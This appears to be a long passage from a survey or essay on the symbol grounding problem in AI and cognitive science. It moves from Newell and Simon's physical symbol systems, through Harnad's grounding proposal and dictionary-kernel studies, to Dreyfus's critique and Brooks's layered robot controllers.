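Newell and Simon require that a symbol can designate any expression, and in early list processing symbols often designated only other expressions. They recall that colleagues asked which list finally held the data and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures. This seems very similar to Harnad's Chinese dictionary, whose user can look up every entry without finding out what a zebra is.

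Symbols can designate outside things as well as other symbols. The robot Shakey's model consisted of expressions in a computer's memory, and some of its symbols designated boxes. But being a physical symbol system does not guarantee a connection to anything outside. Anderson and Perlis (2002) note in *Symbol Systems* that Newell's 1980 paper identifies physical symbol systems with universal machines, which can be programmed to simulate any possible computation. A computer can meet that definition without a camera or any other way of sensing its surroundings.

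Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, accepts that a program running without sensors or effectors no more has meaningful symbols than a rock does, but thinks this hardly matters. An observer can assign meanings to the symbols and find that the program's results make sense, which he says is all cognitive science needs. His example is the word "heart", which people mostly use metaphorically, as in "the heart of the argument". A program that could recognise hearts by sight would be no closer to understanding that phrase, so he would rather study how symbols come to have such uses.

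Touretzky's argument is reasonable advice about what to research, but it does not support the claim that symbols have meaning by definition. He also admits that a pen pal without sensors could only give a fraudulent answer to "go to the window and tell me what you see". He doubts that it could think like a person unless it had mental imagery and could use spatial metaphors, though he believes a system might have those abilities without sensors.

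### Dependence is too easy to find

A computer that runs a long program warms the air in the room, so on the 1976 definition the program is an expression that designates the air. Shakey's use of BOX1 depends on the box, but it also depends on the brightness of the lamps and the paint on the box's edges, so the definition gives no reason to say that BOX1 designates the box and not the lamps. Anderson and Perlis remark that it would be hard to name a physical thing that could not count as a symbol on Newell and Simon's definition.

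A defender can reply that something that designates is a symbol only if it belongs to a system that also stores and combines expressions, which a thermostat does not do. Anderson and Perlis make a similar distinction using the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. Its arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and their angle carries information about the speed only because the engine is driving them. Shakey, by contrast, keeps the symbol BOX1 when its camera points elsewhere and can combine it with other symbols in a plan.

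Vera and Simon cannot easily use this reply, because they also count the simple internal states of some reactive robots as symbols. They even include ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, object that this has "burst the seams" of the physical symbol system hypothesis.

The restriction to expressions narrows down which patterns are symbols, but a symbol that qualifies still depends on many things at once, including the lamps. Newell's reference to a process does not solve this either, since the pushing routine may push in the wrong place if the lamps are too dim. Saying that BOX1 is supposed to track boxes would help, but it brings in a purpose that belonged to the people who built the robot.

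### Mistakes and things that are not there

Suppose that a robot sees a fox at dusk, stores the symbol CAT and tries to pet the fox. Its behaviour depends on the fox, so by the definition CAT designates a fox and the robot has made no mistake. Vera and Simon acknowledge that CAT does not guarantee that a cat is present, because that depends on how accurately the perceptual process encodes the stimulus. But calling the process inaccurate assumes that CAT already means cat. If a symbol instead designates whatever usually causes it, and any other cause is an error, then in a garden where foxes are more common than cats, CAT would designate foxes and storing it on seeing a cat would be the error. Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine has the same problem with its Panamanian coins.

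Newell's account of stored records works better for things that exist but are absent. Augusto imagines a shopper who has lost the shopping list and thinks "I need a can of tomatoes" with no tomatoes in sight. The thought gives the shopper access to what they have stored about tomatoes, some of it from earlier encounters with tomatoes. A long enough chain of records could connect a reader to Napoleon in the same way.

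However, unicorns do not exist, so none has ever left a record. Planning raises the same problem, because Shakey's goal of having a box in room R1 describes a situation that does not exist yet and may never exist. The 1976 paper gives a defender two possible replies. First, Newell and Simon say that the parts of a complex expression and their arrangement determine what it designates, so "horse with a horn" could get its meaning from "horse" and "horn". Second, their account of problem solving allows an expression to designate a test, and Shakey can check its model for a box in R1 whether or not a box is there. A test is enough for a planner, but a thought about unicorns seems to be about unicorns, not about a test for recognising them.

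### Connections that the designer set up

In *Situated action*, a response to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) says that the representations in such models are stored descriptions created by a human interpreter. This fits Shakey, whose builders chose the predicates and wrote the formulas that identified a box from patches of a picture. A critic can conclude that BOX1 is about the box only because the team meant it to be.

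The best reply distinguishes how a connection began from how it works now. Natural selection produced the human eye, and nobody concludes from this that people see only indirectly. If everyone had left the building, Shakey would have gone on updating BOX1 and pushing the box, whereas the expert system would have waited for an answer to its first question. By this test, Shakey's connection to the world does not depend on an interpreter. The reply accounts for mistakes less well, because the team's intentions still determine that the robot is wrong when it takes a shadow for a box. Some researchers therefore require a system to develop its symbols without being given their meanings in advance.

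### Whether the grounding comes from outside the symbolic part

Transducers, such as cameras and motors, turn physical energy into signals, or signals into movement. They do not work by manipulating symbols. Vera and Simon say that perceptual and motor processes supply a system's semantics. A critic can reply that they have then agreed with Harnad that symbols get their meaning from something other than symbols. Searle made much the same point about the robot reply.

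Defenders can say that the hypothesis was always about whole physical systems, and that the camera provides only a small part of the connection to the world. Shakey's camera produced a picture as a set of numbers, and the vision routines used those numbers to find the box. If stored numbers count as symbols, nearly all of what connected BOX1 to the box was symbol manipulation.

Touretzky similarly criticised Harnad for using the word "transduction" to relabel a large part of intelligent behaviour. Interpreting a scene draws on knowledge of objects and involves some problem solving. He thought it made no sense to suppose that a system without innate representations of space, surfaces and objects could learn a category like "horse" from countless images. Neural networks have since learned to recognise horses from large collections of images with far less built in than he thought necessary.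 In systems that use such networks, the connection between the word and the animal depends mostly on learned weights, which few people in 1976 would have called symbol structures.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that explicit symbols and rules account for everything important about intelligence, but less of a problem for the definition. Anderson and Perlis say that the hypothesis does not by definition require perception to be separate from reasoning, though its supporters have tended to build systems that way. They add that the critics do not deny that people reason with symbols. The critics think this reasoning depends on a much larger set of nonsymbolic abilities.

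### Grounding as a matter of degree

Most of these arguments treat grounding as something a symbol either has or lacks. It may be more useful to ask what a symbol tracks, how well, and in which situations. For example, someone standing in a room can usually make a good estimate of how many people are in it. Their estimate gets worse after they leave, and a lifelike robot in poor light could mislead them even while they are there. An observer can study how accurate the estimate is by comparing it with other evidence in many conditions.

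BOX1 does fairly well on such a test as long as Shakey stays in its bare rooms. The path-checking program does worse because it gives false alarms, and both would presumably fail in a furnished house. The approach also partly rules out the lamps as what BOX1 refers to. If the experimenters move the box, the stored position follows it, while changing the lamps only makes the position less accurate. They can therefore check that BOX1 tracks the box without asking what the designers intended.

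This does not turn grounding into meaning, since a good thermometer would score very highly. The result also depends on the observer's categories, so an observer can credit a system with a symbol it does not have. Suppose an animal feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer could use the two feelings as a reliable sign of cold, though the animal may have no symbol for it. Harnad also regards grounding as an empirical problem, but his Total Turing Test sets a much more demanding standard.

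### Permitting a connection and explaining it

Nilsson's phrase "whenever necessary" can mean that the definition of a physical symbol system permits grounding, that some particular system has it, or that the theory explains it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system permits grounding. It allows expressions to designate things outside the machine and does not forbid sensors, so the dictionary argument cannot show that every such system is cut off from the world. Critics who write as if the hypothesis were only about a program manipulating tokens overlook this.

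Whether a given system is grounded depends on how it gets its records and what it does with them. Knowing that it is a physical symbol system is not enough to tell, because the infection program and Shakey could both run on the same computer.

The claim to explain grounding is the weakest. "Behaviour that depends on the object" describes a result that engineers have to bring about. It does not explain how a system comes to respond to cats in particular, or why responding to a fox would be a mistake. Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, calls it naive to claim that current systems have already captured representation, and cites Newell among those who claimed it. But Newell defined symbols within his notion of a system, and proposed only as a hypothesis that they include the symbols people use every day. Vera and Simon's example assumes a perceptual process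 that can already tell a cat from everything else, which is the difficult part to explain.

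## Grounding words in learned categories and definitions

Vera and Simon's system can attach the symbol CAT to cats because it already has a perceptual process that distinguishes cats from everything else. Harnad spent much of his 1990 paper on how a system could acquire such a process. In his proposal, the system learns to recognise some kinds of things through its senses and gives each kind a name. It then combines the names into descriptions of other kinds, including kinds it has never encountered.

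### From a horse to the word "horse"

Light from a horse casts a shape on a retina or a camera's sensor, and Harnad calls that shape a sensory projection. It changes whenever the horse turns or walks away. On his account, the system makes an internal copy that preserves the projection's shape, called an iconic representation or icon. Icons explain how we tell things apart. The system judges how alike two shapes are by laying one icon over the other and measuring the mismatch. It can do this without identifying either shape, and nobody inside the system has to look at the icons.

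Identifying an animal as a horse is a different ability, and Harnad argues that icons cannot provide it. Horses cast endlessly many shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. A horse seen from the side may well look more like a donkey seen from the side than like a horse seen head-on, so how closely two icons match does not show whether the animals are of the same kind. Icons might be enough if kinds were too distinct to confuse.

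In our world, the system needs a filter that discards most of the icon and keeps the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might mistake for them. Harnad calls the filter's output a categorical representation. Which features matter depends on the alternatives. Build may be enough to tell horses from giraffes, but ear length matters once there are mules too. Harnad thinks evolution may have supplied filters for simple features such as stripes, while people have to learn most others, including the one for horses. The name "horse" is an arbitrary response that the system gives whenever the filter detects the features of a horse.

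Harnad suggested a neural network for the learning step. It would receive icons and feedback about their correct names, and adjust its weights until it stopped confusing categories. In 1993 he described the network as a placeholder for any mechanism that could learn the right features, so a failure of neural networks would not have refuted his proposal. The learning step has held up well, since networks trained on large collections of images now recognise horses.

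Harnad does not claim that such a system understands anything yet. Its icon of a horse does not mean a horse, just as a camera's picture of one does not. When the system produces "horse" in front of a horse, it is not stating that this is a horse, because it has only a set of labels so far and no "this" or "is" to combine with them.

### Describing a zebra

Suppose the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way and is then given the description "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". When it first sees a zebra, its horse and stripes filters both respond, this matches the stored description, and the system can name the animal. Harnad says "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two words that describe it. He thinks combining names like this could produce all the other words in a language from a grounded starting set.

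The zebra example shows why Harnad wanted a hybrid system. A purely symbolic program could store the description of a zebra but could not recognise a zebra. A network that only attaches labels could recognise horses but could not use the description. Current systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoners divide the work similarly.

A horse painted with stripes also fits the description, though it is not a zebra. Harnad mentions this case and leaves it as an exercise for the reader. A longer description could exclude painted horses, perhaps by requiring that the animal was born with its stripes, but then the word "born" would need grounding too.

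In the bus program, the rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, which are arbitrary. Harnad says a grounded system is also constrained by the shapes that horses and stripes project onto the senses. Replacing HORSE with an arbitrary string throughout such a system would still change nothing, but a reader could no longer decide that the string stood for a campsite, because the system produces it when horses appear.

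Harnad concluded that a system constrained in both ways might no longer count as a formal symbol system, since his definition requires the rules to act only on the shape of the tokens. A defender of symbolic AI can answer that the filters only decide which tokens the symbolic part receives, and that the "&" in the zebra description works exactly as it does in ordinary logic. Harnad has not shown that this is wrong. He wrote in 1990 that he knew of no formal analysis of such systems, and in 1993 he still described how sensory grounding affects the way symbols combine as "the crucial question".

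### The Total Turing Test

Harnad proposed two tests in 1990 for whether a system's symbols are grounded. The formal test is whether the system has all eight properties of a symbol system. The behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Harnad later remarked that a grounded system may no longer be a formal symbol system, and such a system would fail the formal test. Grounding therefore has to be judged mainly by the behavioural test.

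The Total Turing Test requires a robot to match a person both in conversation and in dealing with objects. No program could pass it without sensors and motors, so Harnad assumes that a successful candidate would be a hybrid.

Harnad set the standard this high because small tasks are weak evidence. Very different mechanisms can tell circles from squares, so a program that does so reveals little about how people do it. Far fewer mechanisms could do everything that people do. But the test can't assess systems that fall well short of a person, which included every system built when he proposed it. He called a network that only names what it senses "a static sensory classifying device". We can learn more about such systems by measuring how well each symbol tracks its object in a range of conditions.

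### How many words need grounding

If someone who has directly learned "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a definition, how many words must be learned directly before definitions can supply the rest? A very small dictionary shows how to work this out.

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse, stripe |
| horse | animal, leg |
| animal | leg |
| leg | animal |
| stripe | line |
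| line | stripe |

A learner can learn a word from this dictionary once they know every word in its definition, so someone who knows none of the words can't start. Someone who already knows "animal" and "stripe" can look up "leg" and "line", then "horse", and finally "zebra". Two words are enough, but one is too few because "animal" and "leg" define each other, as do "stripe" and "line", and the learner must already know a word from each pair. A learner who starts with Harnad's own pair, "horse" and "stripe", can learn "zebra" and "line" but never "animal" or "leg".

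In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) proved that, in any dictionary, a set of known words is enough to learn the rest from definitions exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a circle contains no known word, the learner can't learn any of its words first, because each is defined using another word in the circle. If every circle contains a known word, there is always an unknown word whose definition uses only known words, because otherwise the learner could trace unknown words back through definitions until they formed a circle with no known word. The learner can look up such a word and repeat the process until no unknown words remain.

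*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, 2014) applied this to four English dictionaries. The group repeatedly removed words that appear in no other word's definition and called what was left the Kernel. In the small example, "zebra" goes first and then "horse", which leaves a Kernel of four words. The group then searched the Kernel for the smallest set of words that could define everything else.

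| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The smallest sets contain 1% to 2% of the words in each dictionary. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum but may not reach it, because no known method finds the minimum quickly for every large network of definitions. Cambridge and Longman wrote their dictionaries for learners of English and meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that neither had kept strictly to its list, and that a few hundred words would have been enough.

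The small example has four smallest sets, since either word from each circle will do, and a real dictionary has a huge number. Most of the Kernel is a single large cluster, the Core, in which chains of definitions lead from any word to any other. Around it are many smaller clusters called Satellites, and every smallest set the researchers found includes words from both.

These results quantify Harnad's point that definitions cannot go on forever, but they do not show how anyone learns the starting words. The calculation would be the same for a reader who knew the 373 words by translation from French. A reader who can look up a word may still be unable to recognise the thing it names. Blondin Massé and colleagues illustrated their proof with a fifteen-word dictionary that defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit", so a learner who relied on it could not tell the two fruits apart.

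Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also simplified heavily. They used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, ignored word order, and left out function words such as "if" and "his". Omitting function words matters because some of them may be hard to ground. The fifteen-word dictionary defines "not" only as "not" and "or" only as "or", so every sufficient set must include both, and it is hard to see how anyone could point to an example of "or". Harnad's definition of "zebra" also depends on such a word, "&", to join its two parts.

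Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to deal with multiple meanings by converting the definitions in eight dictionaries into a notation that labels each sense of a word separately. This produced larger Kernels, which they attribute to the notation capturing more of the relations between words. But the conversion lost many definitions, often because two words ended up with the same label, so it is still uncertain how many words a full dictionary requires.

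If people learn the starting words through their senses, they should learn them early, and the words should mostly name concrete things. The evidence for early learning is fairly good. In all four dictionaries that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues studied, people learn Core words earliest, then Satellite words, then the rest. The evidence on concreteness is mixed. Satellite words are more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, but Core words are not. The differences are small, and those in age of learning and concreteness shrink considerably after correction for how common the words are. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to keep learning words from both experience and definitions throughout life, and insist only that some words must come from experience first.

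### Learning by trial and learning by description

A hungry person who cannot tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones could learn by eating them. Someone who knows the difference could instead tell them that the striped grey ones are poisonous. Harnad and his colleagues call learning by trial and error "sensorimotor toil" and learning from descriptions "symbolic theft". The theft is usually harmless, because the person who shares the knowledge still has it.

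Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested whether a learner could apply a name to things it sees after learning that name only from other names. They trained ten small neural networks on 256 pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions, each presented through a simulated retina of 49 units. The networks first learned to sort the pictures by shape, and then to name each shape. In the last stage of training, they received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric". The experimenters then showed them the pictures again to see whether they would call a circle symmetric.

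The networks gave the right answer for symmetry 92% of the time, and eight of the ten met the experimenters' standard of at least 50% correct. Ten control networks that had not learned the shape names from pictures were right 63% of the time, and three met the standard. Chance was about 50%. The controls did better than chance because learning to sort the pictures had already made the networks represent circles and squares more alike than circles and ellipses.

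The networks' internal representations also changed in the way that Harnad's filters require. During training, members of the same category moved closer together, with their average spread falling from 0.315 to 0.172, and the distance between the centres of different categories rose from 0.15 to 1.16. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called categorical perception, in people who learn new categories.

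Another set of networks learned the names of horses, turtles, stripes and spots from pictures. They then received "horse" and "stripes" together with "zebra", and "turtle" and "spots" together with an invented word, "sportoise". The networks had never seen a striped horse, but they named the new animals correctly 83% of the time, against 7% for the controls. Eight of the ten networks succeeded and none of the controls did. However, four of the controls named the zebra correctly every time, which is hard to reconcile with the 7%. Only one of the ten controls ever named the sportoise correctly, so most of them may have favoured one answer.

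These experiments support Harnad's claim that grounding can pass from one name to another. They support his account of language much less, because the "descriptions" were only names presented at the same time. The networks did not have to combine the names into the proposition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and they could not have distinguished a striped horse from a horse standing next to something striped.

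In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad compared the two ways of learning in a separate simulation of artificial foragers. Each forager moved around a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. It had to eat mushrooms with spotted tops, mark the place of those with dark stalks, and, for mushrooms with both features, do both and return later. Three other features were irrelevant. The 20 most successful of every 100 foragers produced the next generation, which inherited none of what they had learned.

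For 200 generations the foragers learned when to eat and when to mark by trial and error. In the next ten, they also had to learn when to return. Some learned this from the mushrooms' features and others only from other foragers' calls for "eat" and "mark". Among the best foragers, those who learned from calls returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for those who learned from features. When Cangelosi and Harnad started a population with 50 of each kind, those who learned from calls replaced the others in fewer than ten generations.

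This shows that learning from others can be beneficial once somebody has learned directly, which fits Harnad's view of what language is for. But the set-up made this result likely. The calls contained none of the irrelevant features that the other foragers had to learn to ignore, and mushrooms were so plentiful that foragers lost nothing by helping a rival. Cangelosi and Harnad describe it as a toy world and leave open whether the result would carry over to human language.

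### Correlation and error

Christiansen and Chater argued in the early 1990s that the internal states of neural networks are no better grounded than symbols. A network's states may vary systematically with its input, but that does not connect them to what the input stands for. Harnad agrees when the input consists of symbols, because the network then only relates symbols to other symbols. He disagrees when the input comes from real objects acting on the system's own sensors, because the system's name for those objects is then causally connected to them.

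By that standard, neither set of simulations fully demonstrates grounding. The foragers received each mushroom as a few on/off signals, one of which meant "spotted top", so the programmers had already picked out the features. The shape networks came closer because they worked from pictures, but the pictures were computer-drawn. In both cases the experimenters also supplied the correct answers during training, and critics object that the meanings in a system trained this way come from people.

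Christiansen and Chater also raised the problem of error. If a concept is only a correlation, it is hard to say how it could be wrong, just as it was hard to say why a robot that stores CAT on seeing a fox has made a mistake. Harnad answers with another mushroom example. A forager eats mushrooms that all look alike, and some make it ill, so it begins to call those toadstools and tries to avoid them. It is wrong whenever it eats a poisonous mushroom or goes hungry when an edible one is available. These consequences train its filters, which may need retraining if it moves to an area where the old features mislead it.

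This is a better account of error than one that relies on a designer's intentions, because the forager gets ill no matter who built it. It works less well when mistakes have no consequences. If a harmless species looks just like the toadstools and nobody ever tastes it, the forager will go on calling it a toadstool. Harnad accepts this because he wants to explain how people sort things rather than what the things really are. That leaves open whether the word "toadstool" refers to a species, to anything poisonous or to anything that looks a certain way.

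The gap matters because a state can have sensorimotor grounding, a tie to perception and action, even when its referent is unclear. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) classifies Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor grounding and argues that it fails to solve the problem he posed. Harnad himself wrote that grounding "does not solve any philosophical problems".

### Things that do not exist and abstract words

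Harnad relies on descriptions to ground words for unicorns, much as a defender of Newell and Simon could. His example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone turns their senses or an instrument on it. Nobody could observe one, but he thinks the phrase is as well grounded as "zebra" provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the description are grounded. This is a good reply for a creature that people can describe with familiar words. But it requires words like "trace" and "whenever" to be grounded too, and these are much harder to learn by looking than "horse".

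Touretzky doubted that even "horse" is a perceptual category like "red" or "striped", and considered it conceptual. Harnad asked for evidence of the difference. People sort horses, games, true sentences and good deeds into categories, he argued, and nothing obvious shows that they sort some of these in a radically different way. He thinks people could learn some uses of "good" from examples of what is and isn't good, and that definitions could supply more abstract words. He does not say which features a filter for goodness would pick out.

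Cangelosi, one of the researchers behind the simulations, reviewed such work in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2011). He thought researchers had made much progress on connecting individual symbols with things and on how a group of agents comes to share a vocabulary. But he wrote that the problem of moving from separate labels to a system in which symbols combine with one another "has not really been solved at all". Most models either used very limited grammar or had the grammatical categories built in from the start. He also listed abstract words such as "beauty" and "time", and function words such as "if" and "the", among the open challenges.

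## The embodiment critique: intelligence built from sensing and acting

Harnad kept symbols but connected them to sensing. Supporters of the embodiment critique think symbols are still the wrong starting point, because most of intelligence lies in sensing and acting and needs few symbols or none. The critique combines several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

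The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday skill and a sense of what matters in a situation cannot be written down as facts and rules. If he was right, no program built only from facts and rules will show general intelligence, and the "sufficient" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis fails. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that most intelligent behaviour needs no symbolic description of the world, which would count against the "necessary" half. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson held that concepts take their structure from the body. If so, people could still reason with symbols, but a machine without a body like ours would lack the concepts that the symbols stand for, or have them only secondhand.

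### Dreyfus and the frame problem

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the 1960s when students from its AI laboratory told him that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. He concluded that AI researchers had unknowingly adopted old philosophical ideas, such as Kant's claim that concepts are rules. He preferred Martin Heidegger's view that we mostly deal with things by using them, not by contemplating objects with properties. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objects that storing the fact that a hammer is for hammering would not capture this, because it leaves out how hammers relate to nails and to building things, and the skill of using one.

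Marvin Minsky, who headed the laboratory, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty lay in knowing which of those facts mattered at a given moment. One form of this difficulty is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that stores a description of the world has to work out which of its facts are still true.

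The problem first came up in logic, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. A strictly logical program given only the rule that pushing a box changes its position cannot conclude that the walls keep their colour. Shakey had 170 starting statements and ten kinds of action, so its programmers would have had to consider 1,700 pairs of action and statement. STRIPS avoided this by assuming that an action changes nothing except the statements listed as its effects. The assumption fails when a list is incomplete. If somebody had left a cup on the box, the robot would have pushed both through the door, but the model would still have placed the cup in the old room. Logicians later found concise ways of stating that things stay the same unless something changes them, and many now regard this narrow version of the problem as solved.

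Dreyfus was more concerned with relevance in general. Minsky had proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. He called these frames, a name unrelated to the frame problem. But a program must recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the description. Dreyfus argued that it would need another frame to tell it which facts are relevant to recognising the party, and then another, without end.

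The regress is less damaging than he thought. It arises only if the program has to consult a stored description at every step, and a defender of symbolic AI can say that some other process, such as one of Harnad's learned filters, recognises the party directly. So the program cannot rely on stored descriptions alone, but it might still use them for much of what it does.

Dreyfus's example of a racing bet is harder to answer. Someone choosing a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past results and competition. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. People who hear of the fight can see that it matters, but no programmer could have listed every such fact beforehand. Fodor, who believed that minds manipulate symbols, agreed that there were "no computational formalisms that show us how to do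 this".

Language models now handle many questions like this one, though nobody wrote rules about jockeys for them. Their success supports Dreyfus's view that lists of facts and rules were the wrong way to capture relevance, but it counts against his view that a sense of relevance depends on having a body, since these models have no body.

Dreyfus's own account starts from skill. A teacher in a classroom learns to ignore the chalk dust in the corners and attend to the marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, the teacher opens a window without considering whether this will affect the writing on the board. He thought that experience changes how the room looks to the teacher, so that the relevant things stand out without inference.

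### Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks worked on symbolic planning and mathematical models of robot movement before turning against them in the mid-1980s. In an interview quoted in *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history of his ideas, Brooks explained why. An insect can fly around with about a hundred thousand neurons, he said, so it can't be doing such complex symbolic mathematics.

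In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative. He argued that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which requires sensors and motors rather than typed input and output. He found that once his group accepted this, they soon stopped needing traditional symbolic representations, because "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something, such as whether the cup has moved, instead of working it out.

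Brooks also complained that the right description of a scene depends on the task. In a standard AI puzzle, a monkey has to move a box to reach some bananas, and the program is told only about boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. A general-purpose vision system that described everything in symbols would therefore be very hard to build, and most of its output would be irrelevant. Brooks also objected that researchers did the difficult part themselves when they chose which facts to represent. Jordanous reproduces his example of a program that knows only that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on it. The same objection applies to Shakey's predicates.

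Brooks's most ambitious argument comes from evolution. On his timeline, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that moving around and sensing a changing environment well enough to survive is the hard part, and that language, expertise and reasoning come fairly easily to a creature that can already do this.

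Brooks considers the reply that symbols were the key invention because progress was so fast once they appeared, and answers that robots built on symbols perform worse than his. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer. A change might take a billion years to occur by chance and still be easy to copy. Language models also reason about many subjects without having learned to move around, so reasoning does not have to come after movement.

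### Layers that connect sensing to action

Most robot builders of the time divided the program into a chain of parts that handled the sensors, built a model of the world, made a plan and drove the motors, so the robot could do nothing until every part existed. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete controller that only kept the robot from hitting things, tested it thoroughly and never changed it again. He then added a layer that made the robot wander, and another that made it head for distant places. He called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones.

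Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Each module also stores a few values, and no module Brooks had written needed as many as sixteen states. An input line keeps only the latest message, so messages often get lost. The modules share no memory, and no central module controls them.

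A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In suppression, a new wire connects to a module's input, and any message on that wire replaces the usual input for a set time. In inhibition, a new wire connects to a module's output, and any message on that wire blocks the output for a set time. In both cases the lower layer keeps running, and it regains control automatically if the higher layer stops sending messages.

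| Layer | What it adds | Its effect on the layers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moves away from objects and stops before hitting them | None |
| 1 | Picks a new direction every ten seconds or so | Its commands replace layer 0's commands to run away |
| 2 | Picks a distant place and heads for it | Its directions replace layer 1's random ones |

Brooks's group ran these layers on Allen, a robot with an off-board computer. Its ring of twelve sonar sensors measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction. One module treats each object as pushing the robot away with a strength of 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the total is large enough, another module commands the robot to turn and move in the direction of the combined push. A third stops the robot if anything is directly ahead.

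Suppose Allen is standing in the middle of a room. The pushes are weak, so layer 0 sends no commands. After a few seconds, a module in layer 2 detects that the robot is idle and inhibits wandering, so the robot stays put while it searches for open space. The sonar picks out the most distant point in the room. Layer 2 converts this into a direction and a distance and sends the direction to layer 1, where it replaces the random directions.

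Layer 1 adds the pull towards the goal to the pushes from the sonar. If the pull has a strength of 2 and there is nothing nearby, Allen goes straight ahead. If a person stands one metre away, ahead and 45 degrees to the left, the sonar adds a push of strength 1 back and to the right, and Allen heads about 29 degrees to the right of the goal. At 70 centimetres the push is about twice as strong, and the robot turns about 69 degrees. If the person steps directly in front, layer 0 stops the robot. A module in layer 2 adds up how far the wheels have moved and keeps sending corrected directions, so Allen goes round the person and carries on to the goal, although no module records that there was a person.

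The same arrangement produced behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. Two people could herd Allen through doorways with only layer 0 running. Sometimes a sonar error made layer 2 choose a goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, and the robot stopped. Layer 2 detected that the robot was idle and looked for somewhere else to go, so Allen could move on without representing the wall as an obstacle to its goal.

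Allen held some information about its surroundings. One module turned the sonar readings into what Brooks called a map of obstacles, and layer 2 stored the distance and direction to its goal. Brooks later said that he had never rejected all representation. Jordanous reports that he objected to complete models of the world and explicit representations of goals, but allowed partial models. Vera and Simon counted even the internal states of such robots as symbols.

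### How little computation the robots needed

In *MIT Mobile Robots*, Flynn and Brooks (1987) describe Allen's off-board computer as far more than the task required. To show this, the group replaced the headlights and tail-lights of two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, with infrared sensors, three at the front of each car and one at the back. Each sensor signalled only whether something was within a certain distance, so the controller could receive just sixteen combinations of readings. The controller fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, the basic circuits of a processor, and could run at a few hundred steps a second.

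The cars avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things. The chasing layer drove a car towards whatever was moving, and the avoidance layer stopped it before it got there. To an onlooker, the car appeared to follow at a respectful distance, though no part of the controller specified this.

Herbert was a more ambitious robot. In 1987 it could only avoid obstacles and follow walls, but by 1990 the group had programmed it to wander into people's offices and take empty soda cans from their desks. It had 24 slow processors, an arm, and a laser scanner that produced a small depth picture every second. Brooks reports that the modules that generated its behaviour sent no messages to one another. The module that found cans drove the robot until its arm was opposite one, and then the wheels stopped. The module that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and started reaching when they were still.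 The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it took the can and withdrew its arm, because nothing in the controller depended on how the can had got there.

Allen and Herbert coped better with ordinary surroundings than Shakey did, without the group painting the furniture or emptying the rooms. But Shakey could accept a goal, such as getting a box into a particular room, and work out the steps, which Allen and Herbert could not do. Brooks's 1986 list of abilities for future layers ended with reasoning about identifiable objects, planning changes to the world and predicting how objects behave. Allen had only got as far as heading for distant places.

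Brooks acknowledged that his robots showed simple behaviour in complicated worlds, whereas traditional AI showed sophisticated reasoning in very simple ones, and that each side hoped its methods would generalise. His list of unsolved problems included how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together. His group also found that robots could not always rely on what they were currently sensing. Its robot Toto had to remember landmarks and which ones were next to each other to reach places it could not sense. Toto stored this map as a network of active modules rather than a list of statements, but the map still represented places out of sensor range.

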